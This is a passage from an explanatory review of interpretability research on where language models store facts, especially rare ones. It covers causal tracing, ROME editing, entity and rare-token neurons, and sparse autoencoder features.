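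They also replaced the answers to 3,334 facts with false ones, trained both models on them, and recorded which neurons' weights changed most. In GPT-2, these neurons overlapped by 80% with the degenerate knowledge neurons and by 61% with knowledge neurons in general, but by only 3% with randomly chosen neurons. The figures for Llama 2 were 82%, 52% and 0.6%. Learning a new answer therefore changes many of the neurons involved in giving the old one. But training tends to change weights that affect the current prediction, so the overlap would be high whether those neurons stored the old fact or only helped to retrieve it.

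### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, approached the problem from the other end. They damaged the model's information about the subject, then looked for the places where repairing the damage would bring the answer back. The method, called causal tracing, runs the model three times on the same prompt:

1. *Clean run.* The model reads "Dante Alighieri was born in", and the researcher records every vector it computes. Suppose "Florence" has a probability of 0.60.
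2. *Corrupted run.* The researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "Dante Alighieri" before the first layer. The model can no longer tell who the sentence is about, and the probability drops to 0.05.
3. *Restored run.* The name is still noisy, but at one position and layer the researcher puts back the vector from the clean run. The later layers then run as usual. Suppose the probability rises to 0.35.

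The indirect effect of that vector is the part of the answer's probability that it brings back:

indirect effect = *P*(restored) − *P*(corrupted)

In this example, restoring the clean vector recovers 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30 of the total loss of 0.55. Repeating the third run for every position and layer shows where restoring the clean vector helps most.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. Adding noise reduced the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. As expected, restoring vectors at the end of the prompt in the last layers helped a great deal, because the model's answer is computed from them. Restoring vectors also helped at a second site, the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers. Restoring a single vector there, at layer 15, raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average.

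At this site, restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Restoring just one MLP layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. Causal tracing can narrow recall down to a token and a range of layers, but ten layers of GPT-2 XL contain tens of thousands of neurons, so it can't show whether a fact has a neuron of its own.

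In a further test, they restored a clean vector at the name but held the MLP outputs at that position in their corrupted state. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of it. The answer must therefore depend on how the middle MLP layers process the name. Meng and colleagues proposed that each of these layers takes in a representation of the subject and adds properties the model has memorised about it, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

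Some individual facts didn't follow this pattern. The decisive token was "Mitsubishi" for the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters and "Madame" for the place where Madame de Montesson died. The second case is more troubling because a French title alone makes a French place of death a good guess, and causal tracing can't distinguish a good guess from a memory. If a model correctly gives Germany as Ilse Varnholt's birthplace, the trace might lead to what the model has learned about German names rather than to a stored fact about her.

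The main finding has held up in other models. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) applied causal tracing to a two-layer toy model and got higher scores for the first MLP layer than for the second. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, extended the test to models that start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, using the text on both sides, instead of writing from left to right. They compared two such models, LLaDA and Dream, with conventional models of similar size, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. In all four, recall depended on early to middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject's name, and on attention in the upper layers where the answer appears.

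In Qwen2.5 and Dream, attention in the early layers also contributed at the subject's name. Dream began training from Qwen's weights, so they are not independent cases. But Meng and colleagues had already seen something similar in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. They suggested that attention's weights might store more of the facts in those models, or that models with fewer layers have to process the whole name within a layer or two. The second explanation needn't involve storage. If a name is split into "Var", "n" and "holt", attention has to combine the pieces before an MLP neuron at "holt" can respond to the full name.

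The effects were weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models. To check whether this was because those models were less confident in their answers, Park and Jo compared facts to which both models in a pair gave similar probabilities, and the difference remained. How concentrated recall appears must therefore depend partly on the kind of model.

### Does a successful edit show where a fact was?

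Causal tracing measures activations, but a model keeps its facts in its weights. To connect the two, Meng and colleagues developed an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Suppose we want the model to say that Dante was born in Paris. Let *a* be the list of all the neuron activations in one MLP layer when the model reads the last token of Dante's name, and let *W* be the matrix made up of the neurons' output vectors. The layer's output is then *Wa*. ROME first searches for a different output, *u*, that would lead the model to answer "Paris". It then replaces *W* with

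*W*′ = *W* + (*u* − *Wa*)*b*ᵀ / (*b*·*a*), where *b* = *C*⁻¹*a*

The matrix *C* describes which activations often occur together in Wikipedia text. Multiplying *W*′ by *a* gives exactly *u*, so Dante's name now produces the new output. For other text, with activations *x*, the layer's output changes in proportion to *b*·*x*. The edit therefore has little effect on text for which *b*·*x* is close to zero, and *C* helps limit how much the edit disturbs the layer's existing behavior.

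The edit uses a pattern of activations across the whole layer instead of a single neuron. The edited fact gets something like its own direction, spread over neurons that the layer also uses for other facts. This shows that an MLP layer can store a fact this way, but ordinary training may not do so.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 records from CounterFact, a dataset they built from facts and false alternatives to them. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in practically every case, and did so for 96.4% of reworded prompts. They also checked similar subjects that the edit should have left alone. The model favoured the true answer for 75.4% of these, compared with 78.1% before editing. By comparison, the editing method based on knowledge neurons hardly worked in GPT-2 XL. The model preferred the new answer in 28.7% of cases with that method,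 and in 22.2% with no edit at all. (Dai and colleagues had developed the method for BERT, where it made the new answer the top prediction in 34.4% of cases.)

ROME worked best at the last token of the subject's name, and edits around layer 18, close to where the tracing effects were strongest, carried over best to new wordings. Meng and colleagues took this to confirm that these layers store facts. But Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) found that tracing results don't predict which layer is best to edit, as they should if tracing showed where a fact is stored.

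Some results from Meng and colleagues also suggest that editing is weak evidence of storage. They used ordinary training to teach a single layer the new answer, and it worked in every case, even though they had chosen layer 1 of GPT-2 XL, far below the layers that tracing had picked out. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, they chose layer 21. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to a model that isn't a transformer, explains that ROME starts from the observation that any linear transformation can be treated as an associative memory. If so, being able to write "Paris" into a layer doesn't show that the layer stored "Florence" before.

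But Meng and colleagues showed more than that ROME could produce the new answer. Its edits were both general and precise, and they worked best near the traced site. Training a single layer had much wider side effects. On similar subjects, the trained GPT-2 XL gave the true answer a higher probability than the new one only 40.4% of the time, and the trained GPT-J only 10.3%. Meng and colleagues had also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. If so, there is no reason to expect the layer with the strongest trace to be the best one to edit. But if any middle layer can store the fact, a successful edit can't show which one training had used.

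The success of an edit depends more consistently on the token position than on the layer. When Park and Jo edited 500 facts at once, using a later method related to ROME, the edits worked best at the last token of the subject in both diffusion models and much worse at tokens after the subject. Edits succeeded across a wide range of layers. The best range overlapped with the one found by tracing but didn't match it exactly, so they chose the layers by testing them.

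They also found that edits in the diffusion models worked for one-token answers but became much less reliable as the answer got longer. The method had prepared each edit only for a fully blank answer, but the model also has to continue from partly completed ones. When Park and Jo included these intermediate stages in preparing the edit, most of the lost performance returned. The edits had failed because of how the model produced the answer, so the failures were poor evidence that the fact was stored elsewhere.

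ROME's edits also work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues explain that changing both "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" takes two edits. That fits the earlier finding that models may recognise Diego Maradona's brother but not Raul's. But ROME looks up the fact using the subject's name, so its edits would be one-way even if the model's own record of the fact worked in both directions.

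### From the name to the answer

Recalling a fact can also depend on several components in sequence. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) followed information through GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts for each model. They blocked attention between chosen positions, a few layers at a time, and measured how much less probable the correct answer became.

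In our example, the model gives its answer at "in", the last word of the prompt. Blocking the flow of information from the subject's name to this position in the middle and upper layers reduced the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking the flow from the other words, such as "was born", in earlier layers reduced it by 35% to 45%. Information about the relation therefore reaches the end of the prompt before information about the subject.

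They next examined what the vector at the subject's name contained by the time the model read from it. They converted the vector into a ranking of tokens and compared the top 50 with words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. By the upper layers, nearly half of the tokens matched. For the American football player Joe Montana, they included "quarterback", "NFL" and "Football". The model had apparently gathered many associations with him, although the prompt required only one. When they switched off MLP or attention layers in groups of ten, they found that the early MLP layers contributed most to adding these associations.

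These associations were not always facts about the subject. The top tokens for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included "Jakarta", but also "Bangkok" and "Thailand". The vector for an obscure person might contain even more of these loose associations. Varnholt's might contain "Germany" and "pottery" but not "Husum".

In the last step, attention at the end of the prompt extracts the requested property. Each attention layer has several heads, which separately select and copy information. Geva and colleagues found that heads performed this extraction in about 70% of the predictions, and that the heads' weights often linked subjects to the relevant properties. Attention may therefore store part of some facts, as well as moving information stored in MLP layers. For example, "Florence" could already be present in the vector at Dante's name, or the link from Dante to Florence could be partly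 in the weights of a head that reads this vector.

A neuron that responds only to Dante, like the entity neurons described earlier, would fit the first stage. Damaging it would stop the model from naming Florence even if the link to Florence were stored elsewhere. The study doesn't show whether the model processes rarer subjects in the same stages, because it included only prompts that the model completed correctly.

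### Neurons that serve a whole relation

Some neurons seem to be specific to a relation, regardless of the subject. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for these in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. For each of 12 relations, such as a company's chief executive or a person's mother, they ranked neurons by how well their activity distinguished prompts about that relation from other prompts. They then set the activity of the top 3,000 to zero. This was about 0.4% of the neurons in the smaller model, counting each output of the three weight matrices in every MLP layer as a neuron.

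Switching off the neurons found in the search considerably reduced accuracy for most relations, as tested on 50 other facts per relation about subjects not used in the search. Switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference. Since the subjects were new, the neurons couldn't have been storing only the facts used to find them. Neurons of this kind would be needed to answer a prompt about Dante's birthplace, but they would also help recall other people's birthplaces.

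The effect built up gradually. Liu and colleagues tested 103 facts that the 7-billion-parameter model still recalled after losing 1,000 of these neurons, but not after losing 3,000. When they switched off only the additional 2,000, the model got just 25 of the 103 wrong. Most of the failures therefore came from the combined loss, not from a small group of neurons. The smaller model also became better at naming people's mothers when they switched off the neurons for any of five other relations. One would expect this kind of interference if relations shared storage.

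They also compared facts by training frequency, which few of these experiments do. They split the facts each model had originally recalled into those it still recalled after losing the 3,000 neurons and those it now got wrong. Llama 2's training data isn't public, so they estimated frequency by counting the documents in Dolma, an open collection of 3 trillion tokens, that contained both a fact's subject and its object. The facts still recalled appeared in more documents on average than the lost ones for 9 of the 12 relations in the smaller model and 9 of the 11 in the larger one. Across relations, the difference was statistically significant for the larger model (*p* = 0.03) but not for the smaller one (*p* = 0.11).

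So rarer facts appear to be more fragile when a model loses neurons that serve the whole relation, but this doesn't require the model to store them differently. Suppose it scores "Florence" far above any other birthplace for Dante, but "Husum" only slightly above "Hamburg" for Varnholt. The same damage could then change the answer about Varnholt but not the one about Dante. Common facts could also have the kind of backups that Chen and colleagues describe. Even a neuron dedicated to Varnholt's birthplace might be useless once the model had lost the neurons that help it recognise a question about birthplaces. The result also depends on average document counts, which a few very common facts could dominate.

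### Which facts do the tests include?

Studies of how a model recalls a fact usually begin with facts it recalls correctly, because a researcher can't trace the recall of an answer the model doesn't give. But this selection also affects how common the facts in the experiment are.

| Study | What it tested | Did the model have to know the fact? |
|---|---|---|
| Geva and colleagues, 2020 | Patterns in Wikipedia text | Not applicable |
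| Dai and colleagues, search for neurons | 27,738 facts from ParaRel | No such requirement described |
| Meng and colleagues, causal tracing | 1,000 facts from CounterFact | Yes |
| Meng and colleagues, editing GPT-2 XL | 7,500 records from CounterFact | Apparently not |
| Geva and colleagues, 2023 | About 1,200 CounterFact prompts per model | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues, frequency comparison | Facts from 12 relations | Yes |

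Kandpal and colleagues' accuracy figures suggest how strong the bias could be. Suppose a researcher starts with 1,000 facts that have around ten relevant documents each and 1,000 that have ten thousand each, and keeps only those the largest BLOOM model knows. About 250 of the rarer facts and at least 550 of the more common ones would remain. The imbalance would probably be greater in the tracing studies, because their models are much smaller.

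Meng and colleagues built CounterFact from ParaRel, an existing collection of facts and prompt templates whose subjects and objects all have entries in Wikidata, an open database. They did not select facts by how often they appear in training data. CounterFact's 21,919 records cover 20,391 subjects but only 749 different objects, so many unfamiliar people could share a few familiar answers, which makes guessing easier. Park and Jo found that about 98% of the replacement answers in CounterFact were a single token in LLaDA's vocabulary, compared with 17% in another dataset, KAMEL. The name of a small town such as Husum might take two or more tokens, so CounterFact contains few answers like it.

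If the model isn't required to recall each fact, the search for knowledge neurons may select neurons for facts it doesn't contain. BERT's initial perplexity on birthplaces was 1,450, which means that it typically gave the correct answer a probability of about 1 in 1,450, so it evidently couldn't recall many of them. The search has no obvious way to return nothing, because it keeps every neuron that scores at least a fifth as high as the best one, even if the best score is tiny. The editing tests avoid this problem because they supply the new fact themselves, but for the same reason they can't show where the model stored an old one.

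Rare facts are also harder to trace, even when the model knows them. If "Husum" has a probability of only 0.04 in the clean run, adding noise can reduce it by at most 0.04, so the restored run has little to recover. Park and Jo partly correct for this by dividing the recovered probability by the amount lost. A recovery from 0.01 to 0.025, when the clean value is 0.04, then counts as 50%, the same as a recovery from 0.10 to 0.35 when the clean value is 0.60. But dividing by a small number magnifies random variation. Park and Jo note that localisation tends to be sharper for facts the model is confident about, so a blurred trace for Varnholt might reflect low confidence instead of more widely distributed storage.

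A fairer comparison would match common and rare facts by the model's confidence, as Park and Jo did when comparing models, and count training documents, as Liu and colleagues did. It would also need an equally obscure person with a similar name and a different birthplace to check that the model wasn't just guessing a German town.

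## Do single entities and rare tokens have neurons or directions of their own?

Researchers can search a model for a neuron or direction that responds to a chosen entity, token or concept, instead of tracing how the model recalls a particular fact. They have done this for popular entities, rare tokens, and concepts that range from common to rare, such as the chemical elements. None of these is a rare fact, so the results are only indirect evidence about rare facts.

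### Neurons for popular entities

Yona and colleagues use the term "entity cell" for a neuron like the one they found for Obama. To find one, they put the entity's name into prompts such as "The origin of Barack Obama" and recorded the activation *a* of every MLP neuron in Qwen2.5-7B at the last token of the name. Some neurons are usually much more active than others, so they rescaled each activation:

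*z* = (*a* − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *μ* and *σ* are the neuron's mean and standard deviation over 399 generic prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in". They then ranked the neurons by a stability score:

stability = (mean of *z*)² / (standard deviation of *z*)

Suppose one neuron has *z* values of 10 and 12 on two prompts about Dante, and another has values of 4 and 20. Their scores are 11²/1 = 121 and 12²/8 = 18. The first neuron scores higher because its values vary less, even though the second is more active on average. Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity, which they acknowledge can make individual results unstable. The model has about half a million neurons, so a few may score highly just because their two values happened to be close.

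The score doesn't penalise a neuron for also responding to other entities, so a neuron that responded to every American president could have ranked first for Lincoln, Obama and Trump. But the 200 searches returned 197 different neurons, so most of the top neurons distinguish between the names on the list. For 99% of the entities, the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5 of the model's 28 layers.

Neurons in such early layers seem to respond to the entity rather than the spelling of its name. Most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron, and so did "Paris" written in different scripts. Mexico and New Mexico have different top neurons, even though the names end in the same word. The evidence is weaker for titles that are also ordinary words, such as *Cars*, *Up* and *Friends*, because a neuron that responds steadily to "The origin of Cars" may be responding to cars rather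 than the film.

Yona and colleagues scaled recall in the ablation test so that 1 was the model's normal performance and 0 was its performance when an unfamiliar name replaced the entity's. Obama's score of 0.123 after ablation means the model did only slightly better than if it had never encountered him. A neuron passed the test if ablating it substantially reduced recall about its matched entity without damaging the model more generally, and 131 of the 200 neurons passed. The pass rate was 68% for places and 54% for people. The neurons matched to George Washington, Mark Twain and China failed, so recall about even a very famous entity may not depend on any one neuron.

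In the injection test described earlier, activating the matched neuron recovered 63.3% of the answers. Activating another entity's neuron recovered 1.8%, the same as using the average entity vector without activating any neuron. Of 79 entities, 41 passed with one neuron and 42 with several, so adding more neurons hardly helped.

However, the injections may have been far stronger than anything that happens in normal use. If a neuron's average activation is *m* and the entity's name normally produces *v*, Yona and colleagues set the activation to

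*m* + *α*(*v* − *m*)

Setting *α* to 1 reproduces the neuron's normal response to the name. The researchers tried nine values from 1 to 200 and kept the best one for each entity. A value of 200 pushes the neuron 200 times as far from its average as the name normally does. The poor results for other entities' neurons suggest that the matched neurons carry information about their own entities. But the test doesn't show that one neuron is enough at its normal strength.

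Some of these neurons are not exclusive to one entity. Besides the shared neurons for Japan and Madrid mentioned earlier, there is one for both Troy and Helen of Troy. It passed the ablation test for the city but not for the woman, so recall of facts about her must depend more on other parts of the network. Sharing may be much more common than these three pairs suggest, because the search could reveal it only when both entities were on the list of 200 and had the same top neuron. The top neuron for Obama, for example, could also respond strongly to thousands of untested names.

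The results are also much weaker outside the Qwen family. In the comparison below, an entity passed the injection test if activating up to five neurons restored the answer's probability to at least 30% of normal and did clearly better than the controls.

| Model | Entities that passed ablation, out of 200 | Of these, entities that passed injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
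| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

The effect was less selective in OLMo, where ablating an entity's neuron also damaged recall about the control entity. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B had the same top neuron as the original for 190 of the 200 entities, but it started from the original's weights. Qwen3-8B, a newer model from the same developer, gave more mixed results.

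Llama and Mistral are about as large as Qwen2.5-7B and presumably store many of the same facts about famous people and places. If they recall those facts without a dominant neuron for each entity, such neurons aren't a general requirement for recall. But the search may have missed some of these neurons, since the top neurons in the other families were often in later layers and more spread out.

Yona and colleagues write that these neurons are more common for popular entities, but all 200 entities they tested were popular. The list includes a few lesser-known people, such as Mary, Princess Royal and Countess of Harewood. Her neuron failed the ablation test, but so did Mark Twain's. An entity as obscure as Ilse Varnholt would be hard to test this way, because the ablation score depends on how much better the model answers questions about her than about an unfamiliar name. If the model has learned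 little about her, that difference is close to zero, and a small random change could look like a large effect.

### Neurons that affect rare tokens

Some neurons in the last MLP layer have an unusually large effect on how well a model predicts rare tokens. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, called them rare-token neurons. (This is a different team from the one that studied relation-specific neurons.) They used mean ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation *n* with its average *n̄* and leaves everything else alone:

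new final vector = old final vector + (*n̄* − *n*)*v*

They ablated each neuron in turn and measured how much the loss changed on 25,088 tokens of web text. The loss is −ln *P*, where *P* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If ablation halves *P* from 0.02 to 0.01, the loss rises by 0.69, and if it doubles *P* to 0.04, the loss falls by 0.69. A neuron's influence is the average absolute change in loss, so both cases count as 0.69. The most influential neurons therefore include some that make rare tokens more probable and others that make them less probable.

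When they ranked the neurons by influence, most of the influential ones followed a power law:

log(influence) ≈ −*κ* log(rank) + *β*

But the neurons at the very top lay above this line, forming a "plateau". In Pythia-410M, one of a family of open models with public training data, the plateau contained 1.7% of the final layer's neurons. It was absent early in training and grew gradually.

Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Distributed Specialization*, ranked neurons by their influence on rare and common tokens in Pythia and GPT-2 models of several sizes. About 1% of neurons formed a plateau of high influence for rare tokens, but there was no plateau for common tokens. Liu (2025), in *No Clustering, No Routing*, found a smaller plateau of 15 to 20 neurons, also only for rare tokens. For common tokens, influence fell with rank as a power law with exponent *κ* = 1.84, so the neuron at rank 100 was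 about a seventieth as influential as the one at rank 10.

The studies defined rare tokens differently. *Emergent Specialization* used correctly spelled English words in the less frequent half of the vocabulary. *Distributed Specialization*, the later study, removed the very rarest tokens from its main comparison because they behaved erratically, and then kept those below the 15th percentile of frequency. The plateau appeared under both definitions, but the removed tokens might seem the closest match to rare facts.

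The plateau doesn't by itself show that these neurons are selective for rare tokens. Each ranking lists the neurons that matter most for either rare or common tokens, so the same neuron could rank near the top for both. The common-token ranking has no plateau, which means only that no small group of neurons stands out from the rest.

Rare tokens also tend to have low probabilities, which affects the measurement. Adding a small amount *δ* to a token's score, before the model converts scores into probabilities, reduces the loss by about *δ*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the token's probability. With *δ* = 0.1, the loss falls by about 0.1 when *P* is 0.01 but only 0.01 when *P* is 0.9. The same neuron can therefore seem ten times as influential for the less probable token. This makes comparisons between rare and common tokens harder to interpret, though it probably doesn't explain why a few neurons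 rise above the line. Liu matched rare and common tokens by length, part of speech and position in the sentence, but not by the probability the model gave them.

Liu, Wang and Li also asked whether the influential neurons form a separate module. They used an algorithm that sorts neurons into groups that tend to be active together, then calculated a modularity score, which is higher when the groups are more distinct. (They describe the neurons as "spatially distributed", but neurons in an MLP layer have no spatial arrangement, so this refers to patterns of activity.)

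| Model | Modularity of plateau neurons | Modularity of random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| GPT-2, 774 million | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 0.27 | 0.18 |

They concluded that the neurons don't form modules, because the difference was statistically significant only in the largest Pythia model. But the score was higher for plateau neurons in all five models, and about twice as high in most of them. If there were no real difference and the models were independent, the chance of a higher score in all five would be 1 in 32. Liu used a different measure of which neurons are active together and found no difference from random neurons. The evidence against modules is therefore less clear than either paper's conclusion suggests.

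The tests for a separate attention route gave more consistent results. If rare tokens had their own route, a few attention heads should affect the plateau neurons much more than the others do. Liu, Wang and Li found that removing any single head had little effect, whether they chose it for its influence or at random. Removing all the heads in a layer reduced the neurons' activity by 45% to 50%. Attention patterns were also similar for rare and common tokens, with a correlation of 0.89.

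Plateau neurons appear to be slightly more coordinated than they would be if each served a different rare token, since they would then usually be active at different times. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, capturing 95% of the variation in their activity took 72% as many directions as there were neurons, compared with 89% for random neurons. But the coordination is weak. *Emergent Specialization* reports average correlations of at most 0.052 among the neurons that make rare tokens more probable and among those that make them less probable. In the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, both averages were lower than the average among random neurons.

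There are also far too few plateau neurons for each rare token to have its own. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, but 1% of the final layer in its largest version is only 64 neurons, so each plateau neuron must affect many rare tokens. Liu, Wang and Li build on work by Stolfo and colleagues (2024), who found neurons that raise or lower a token's score according to its frequency. Such a neuron can make all rare tokens more probable without containing information about any one of them.

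So these neurons may be specialised for rare tokens as a class, but they aren't dedicated to individual tokens. Ablating them affects the model's predictions, which is some evidence that they're necessary, though loss can change without the model getting the next token wrong. None of the three papers tests whether activating a neuron is sufficient to make the model produce a particular rare token.

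The inference from rare tokens to rare facts is even weaker. A rare name may consist entirely of common tokens, and a common fact may have a rare token as its answer. The plateau neurons are also in the last layer, after the model has done most of the processing needed to recall a fact. If one of them made rare place names more probable, it would help the model say "Husum", but it would help just as much with the name of any other small town, including wrong answers to the question about Varnholt. To choose Husum, the model needs information that links the town to Varnholt, and these experiments don't show where that information is. Liu, Wang and Li studied next-token prediction in ordinary text and note that they have not tested whether the neurons matter for answering questions.

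### Directions for common and rare concepts

A concept could have its own direction in the residual stream even if no neuron is dedicated to it. To look for such directions, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on another model's activations. It learns a large set of directions, called a dictionary, and tries to rebuild each activation vector *x* from only a few of them:

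*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a direction of length one, each *f* is the strength of that direction in this vector, and *b* is a constant. The strengths can't be negative. Training minimises

|error|² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ + …)

The first part rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes each active direction, so most of the strengths are zero for any given vector. Researchers call each direction, together with its strength, a feature.

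In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token. The dictionaries included features for famous people such as Albert Einstein and Rosalind Franklin, countries, and individual landmarks.

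The feature for the Golden Gate Bridge passes some of the tests for a dedicated unit. When it was strongly active, the text almost always referred to the bridge, and it responded to the bridge's name in several languages. When Templeton and colleagues set it to ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This is a form of sufficiency, although the strength was again far outside the normal range. The feature also responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges, so it is not perfectly selective.

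These features mostly don't correspond to single neurons. Templeton and colleagues took a random sample of features from the smallest dictionary and compared each one's activity with that of every neuron in earlier layers. For 82% of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. So an entity can have its own direction while its representation is spread over many neurons. This doesn't contradict the results for Qwen, because the models and layers differ. Also, a neuron that helps identify an entity early on need not match the direction that represents it later.

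### Larger dictionaries contain rarer concepts

To see which concepts had features, Templeton and colleagues chose between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They gave the model a prompt naming each concept and took the five features that were most active on the last token. Claude then described what each feature responded to, and a person judged whether any description specifically identified the concept. They estimated each concept's frequency by searching for its name in text similar to the dictionary's training data. (This overcounts words such as "lead", which is an element and a verb.)

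Common concepts usually had features and rare ones usually didn't, though larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts. The chance of finding a feature for a concept passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live features. A feature counted as live if it was active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. The numbers of live features below are calculated from the reported proportions of inactive features.

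| Features in the dictionary | Inactive in the sample | Live features | Approximate threshold frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.03 million | Slightly below 1 in 1 million tokens |
| 4.19 million | 35% | 2.7 million | Slightly below 1 in 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | Slightly below 1 in 12 million |

This pattern has a simple explanation if a concept without a feature adds a fixed amount of error every time it occurs. Giving the concept a feature then reduces error in proportion to the concept's frequency, so a dictionary with room for *N* concepts does best by covering the *N* most common ones. If the frequencies are Zipfian, doubling the number of live features halves the threshold frequency.

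*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) analyzes a model of this kind, in which larger dictionaries learn concepts in decreasing order of frequency. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a growing dictionary approximately recovers more and more of the most prevalent features. *Position* (2025), a paper about whether autoencoders find the same features each time, includes a simulation in which almost all of the dictionary's features were for common concepts and hardly any were for rare ones.

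Making the dictionary larger may not be enough to capture rare concepts. Some common concepts vary continuously and occupy a curve or surface instead of a single direction, and a dictionary can keep reducing its error by covering that shape in finer detail. In one simulation from *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling*, a dictionary with 100 million features represented only 3 million concepts because it used most of its features on a single common one.

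Current dictionaries would be far too small to include an entity such as Varnholt. If her name occurs ten times in ten trillion tokens of training text, or once per trillion, then by the rule above a dictionary would need about a trillion live features before it was likely to include her. That is more than 80,000 times as many as the largest of the three dictionaries had. Even if a dictionary did have a feature for her, the method for identifying live features would probably count it as dead, because a feature active once per trillion tokens would almost certainly be inactive in a sample of 10 million. Some of the supposedly dead features may therefore represent rare concepts.

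### A missing feature may still be in the model

Templeton and colleagues used three dictionaries of different sizes to describe activations from the same version of Claude 3 Sonnet. If the largest dictionary has a feature for a rare chemical element and the smallest doesn't, the model still contains the same information about that element. A larger dictionary may find more of the rare concepts already in a model, but this doesn't show that a larger model would represent more of them.

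Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name streets in many of them, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest dictionary. The model clearly had information about the missing boroughs. They might have had directions of their own that the dictionary didn't find, or the model might have represented each one using a combination of other features. As Templeton and colleagues point out, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to identify New York City.

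The model could represent Varnholt in the same way, by combining features for potters, women and North Frisia. That combination might distinguish her from most other people without a direction of her own. But if the model used the same combination for another potter from the region, it would need something more to store a different birthplace for each.

Finding a feature for a concept also doesn't prove that the model represents the concept as a single unit. Suppose the model represents a person by adding three directions at right angles, each with a strength of 1. If a dictionary uses a separate feature for each direction, the penalty is 3*λ*. If it instead uses one feature that points along their sum, which has length √3, the penalty falls to about 1.73*λ* with no loss of accuracy. Training may therefore create a feature for the combination if it occurs often enough to justify using one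 up, even though the model itself uses the three parts separately.

The level of detail depends on the size of the dictionary. One feature for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. To find out whether the model itself uses such fine distinctions, researchers would have to change the features and observe the effects. Templeton and colleagues did this for some features, but their frequency analysis tested only whether a feature responded to the concept. The analysis therefore provides evidence of selectivity, but not of necessity or sufficiency.

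When a rare concept has no feature, it's also unclear whether Claude saw too few examples to form a direction for it, or the autoencoder saw too few to find that direction. The autoencoder's training text was similar to Claude's, so a concept that was rare in one was probably rare in the other.

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, partly separated these explanations by changing the dictionary's training data while keeping the model fixed. They started with a general-purpose dictionary of 16,384 features for one layer of Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google. They trained one copy further on general web text and another on passages from the same collection that resembled physics papers.

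To compare the two dictionaries, they counted a token as covered if it was among the ten tokens whose probability at least one feature would raise the most. The dictionary trained on physics passages covered a considerably larger share of the rare tokens in physics papers than the general one did. Since the model and the number of features were the same, the general dictionary must have missed these tokens because of how it was trained.

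This test also concerns rare tokens, many of them physics terms. A feature can make a technical term more probable without containing any particular fact about it, just as a feature for Husum needn't contain the fact that Varnholt was born there.

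## Is there room for one unit per fact, and how can facts share units?

Qwen2.5-7B, the model with the clearest entity neurons, has 28 layers of 18,944 MLP neurons each, or 530,432 in total. Experiments on smaller models suggest that a transformer can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. If a fact takes 50 bits, Qwen's 7.6 billion parameters could hold about 300 million facts, more than 500 per neuron. Even if the model used only 1% of that capacity, it would hold nearly six facts per neuron.

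Most facts in such a model therefore can't have their own MLP neuron. A small minority could, but there are too many rare facts for them to be that minority, since they made up 90% of the earlier Zipfian example. Half a million neurons would be enough to give one to each of the best-known entities, such as Obama.

Each fact could still have its own combination of neurons. Half a million neurons form about 140 billion pairs, far more than the number of facts. But each neuron would belong to many pairs, and facts that share neurons can interfere with one another.

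### How much a parameter can store

The figure of 2 bits comes from Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer, and trained transformers from scratch only on these people's biographies. Because they drew the facts at random, they knew how much information the biographies contained, and a model couldn't predict a fact it hadn't learned.

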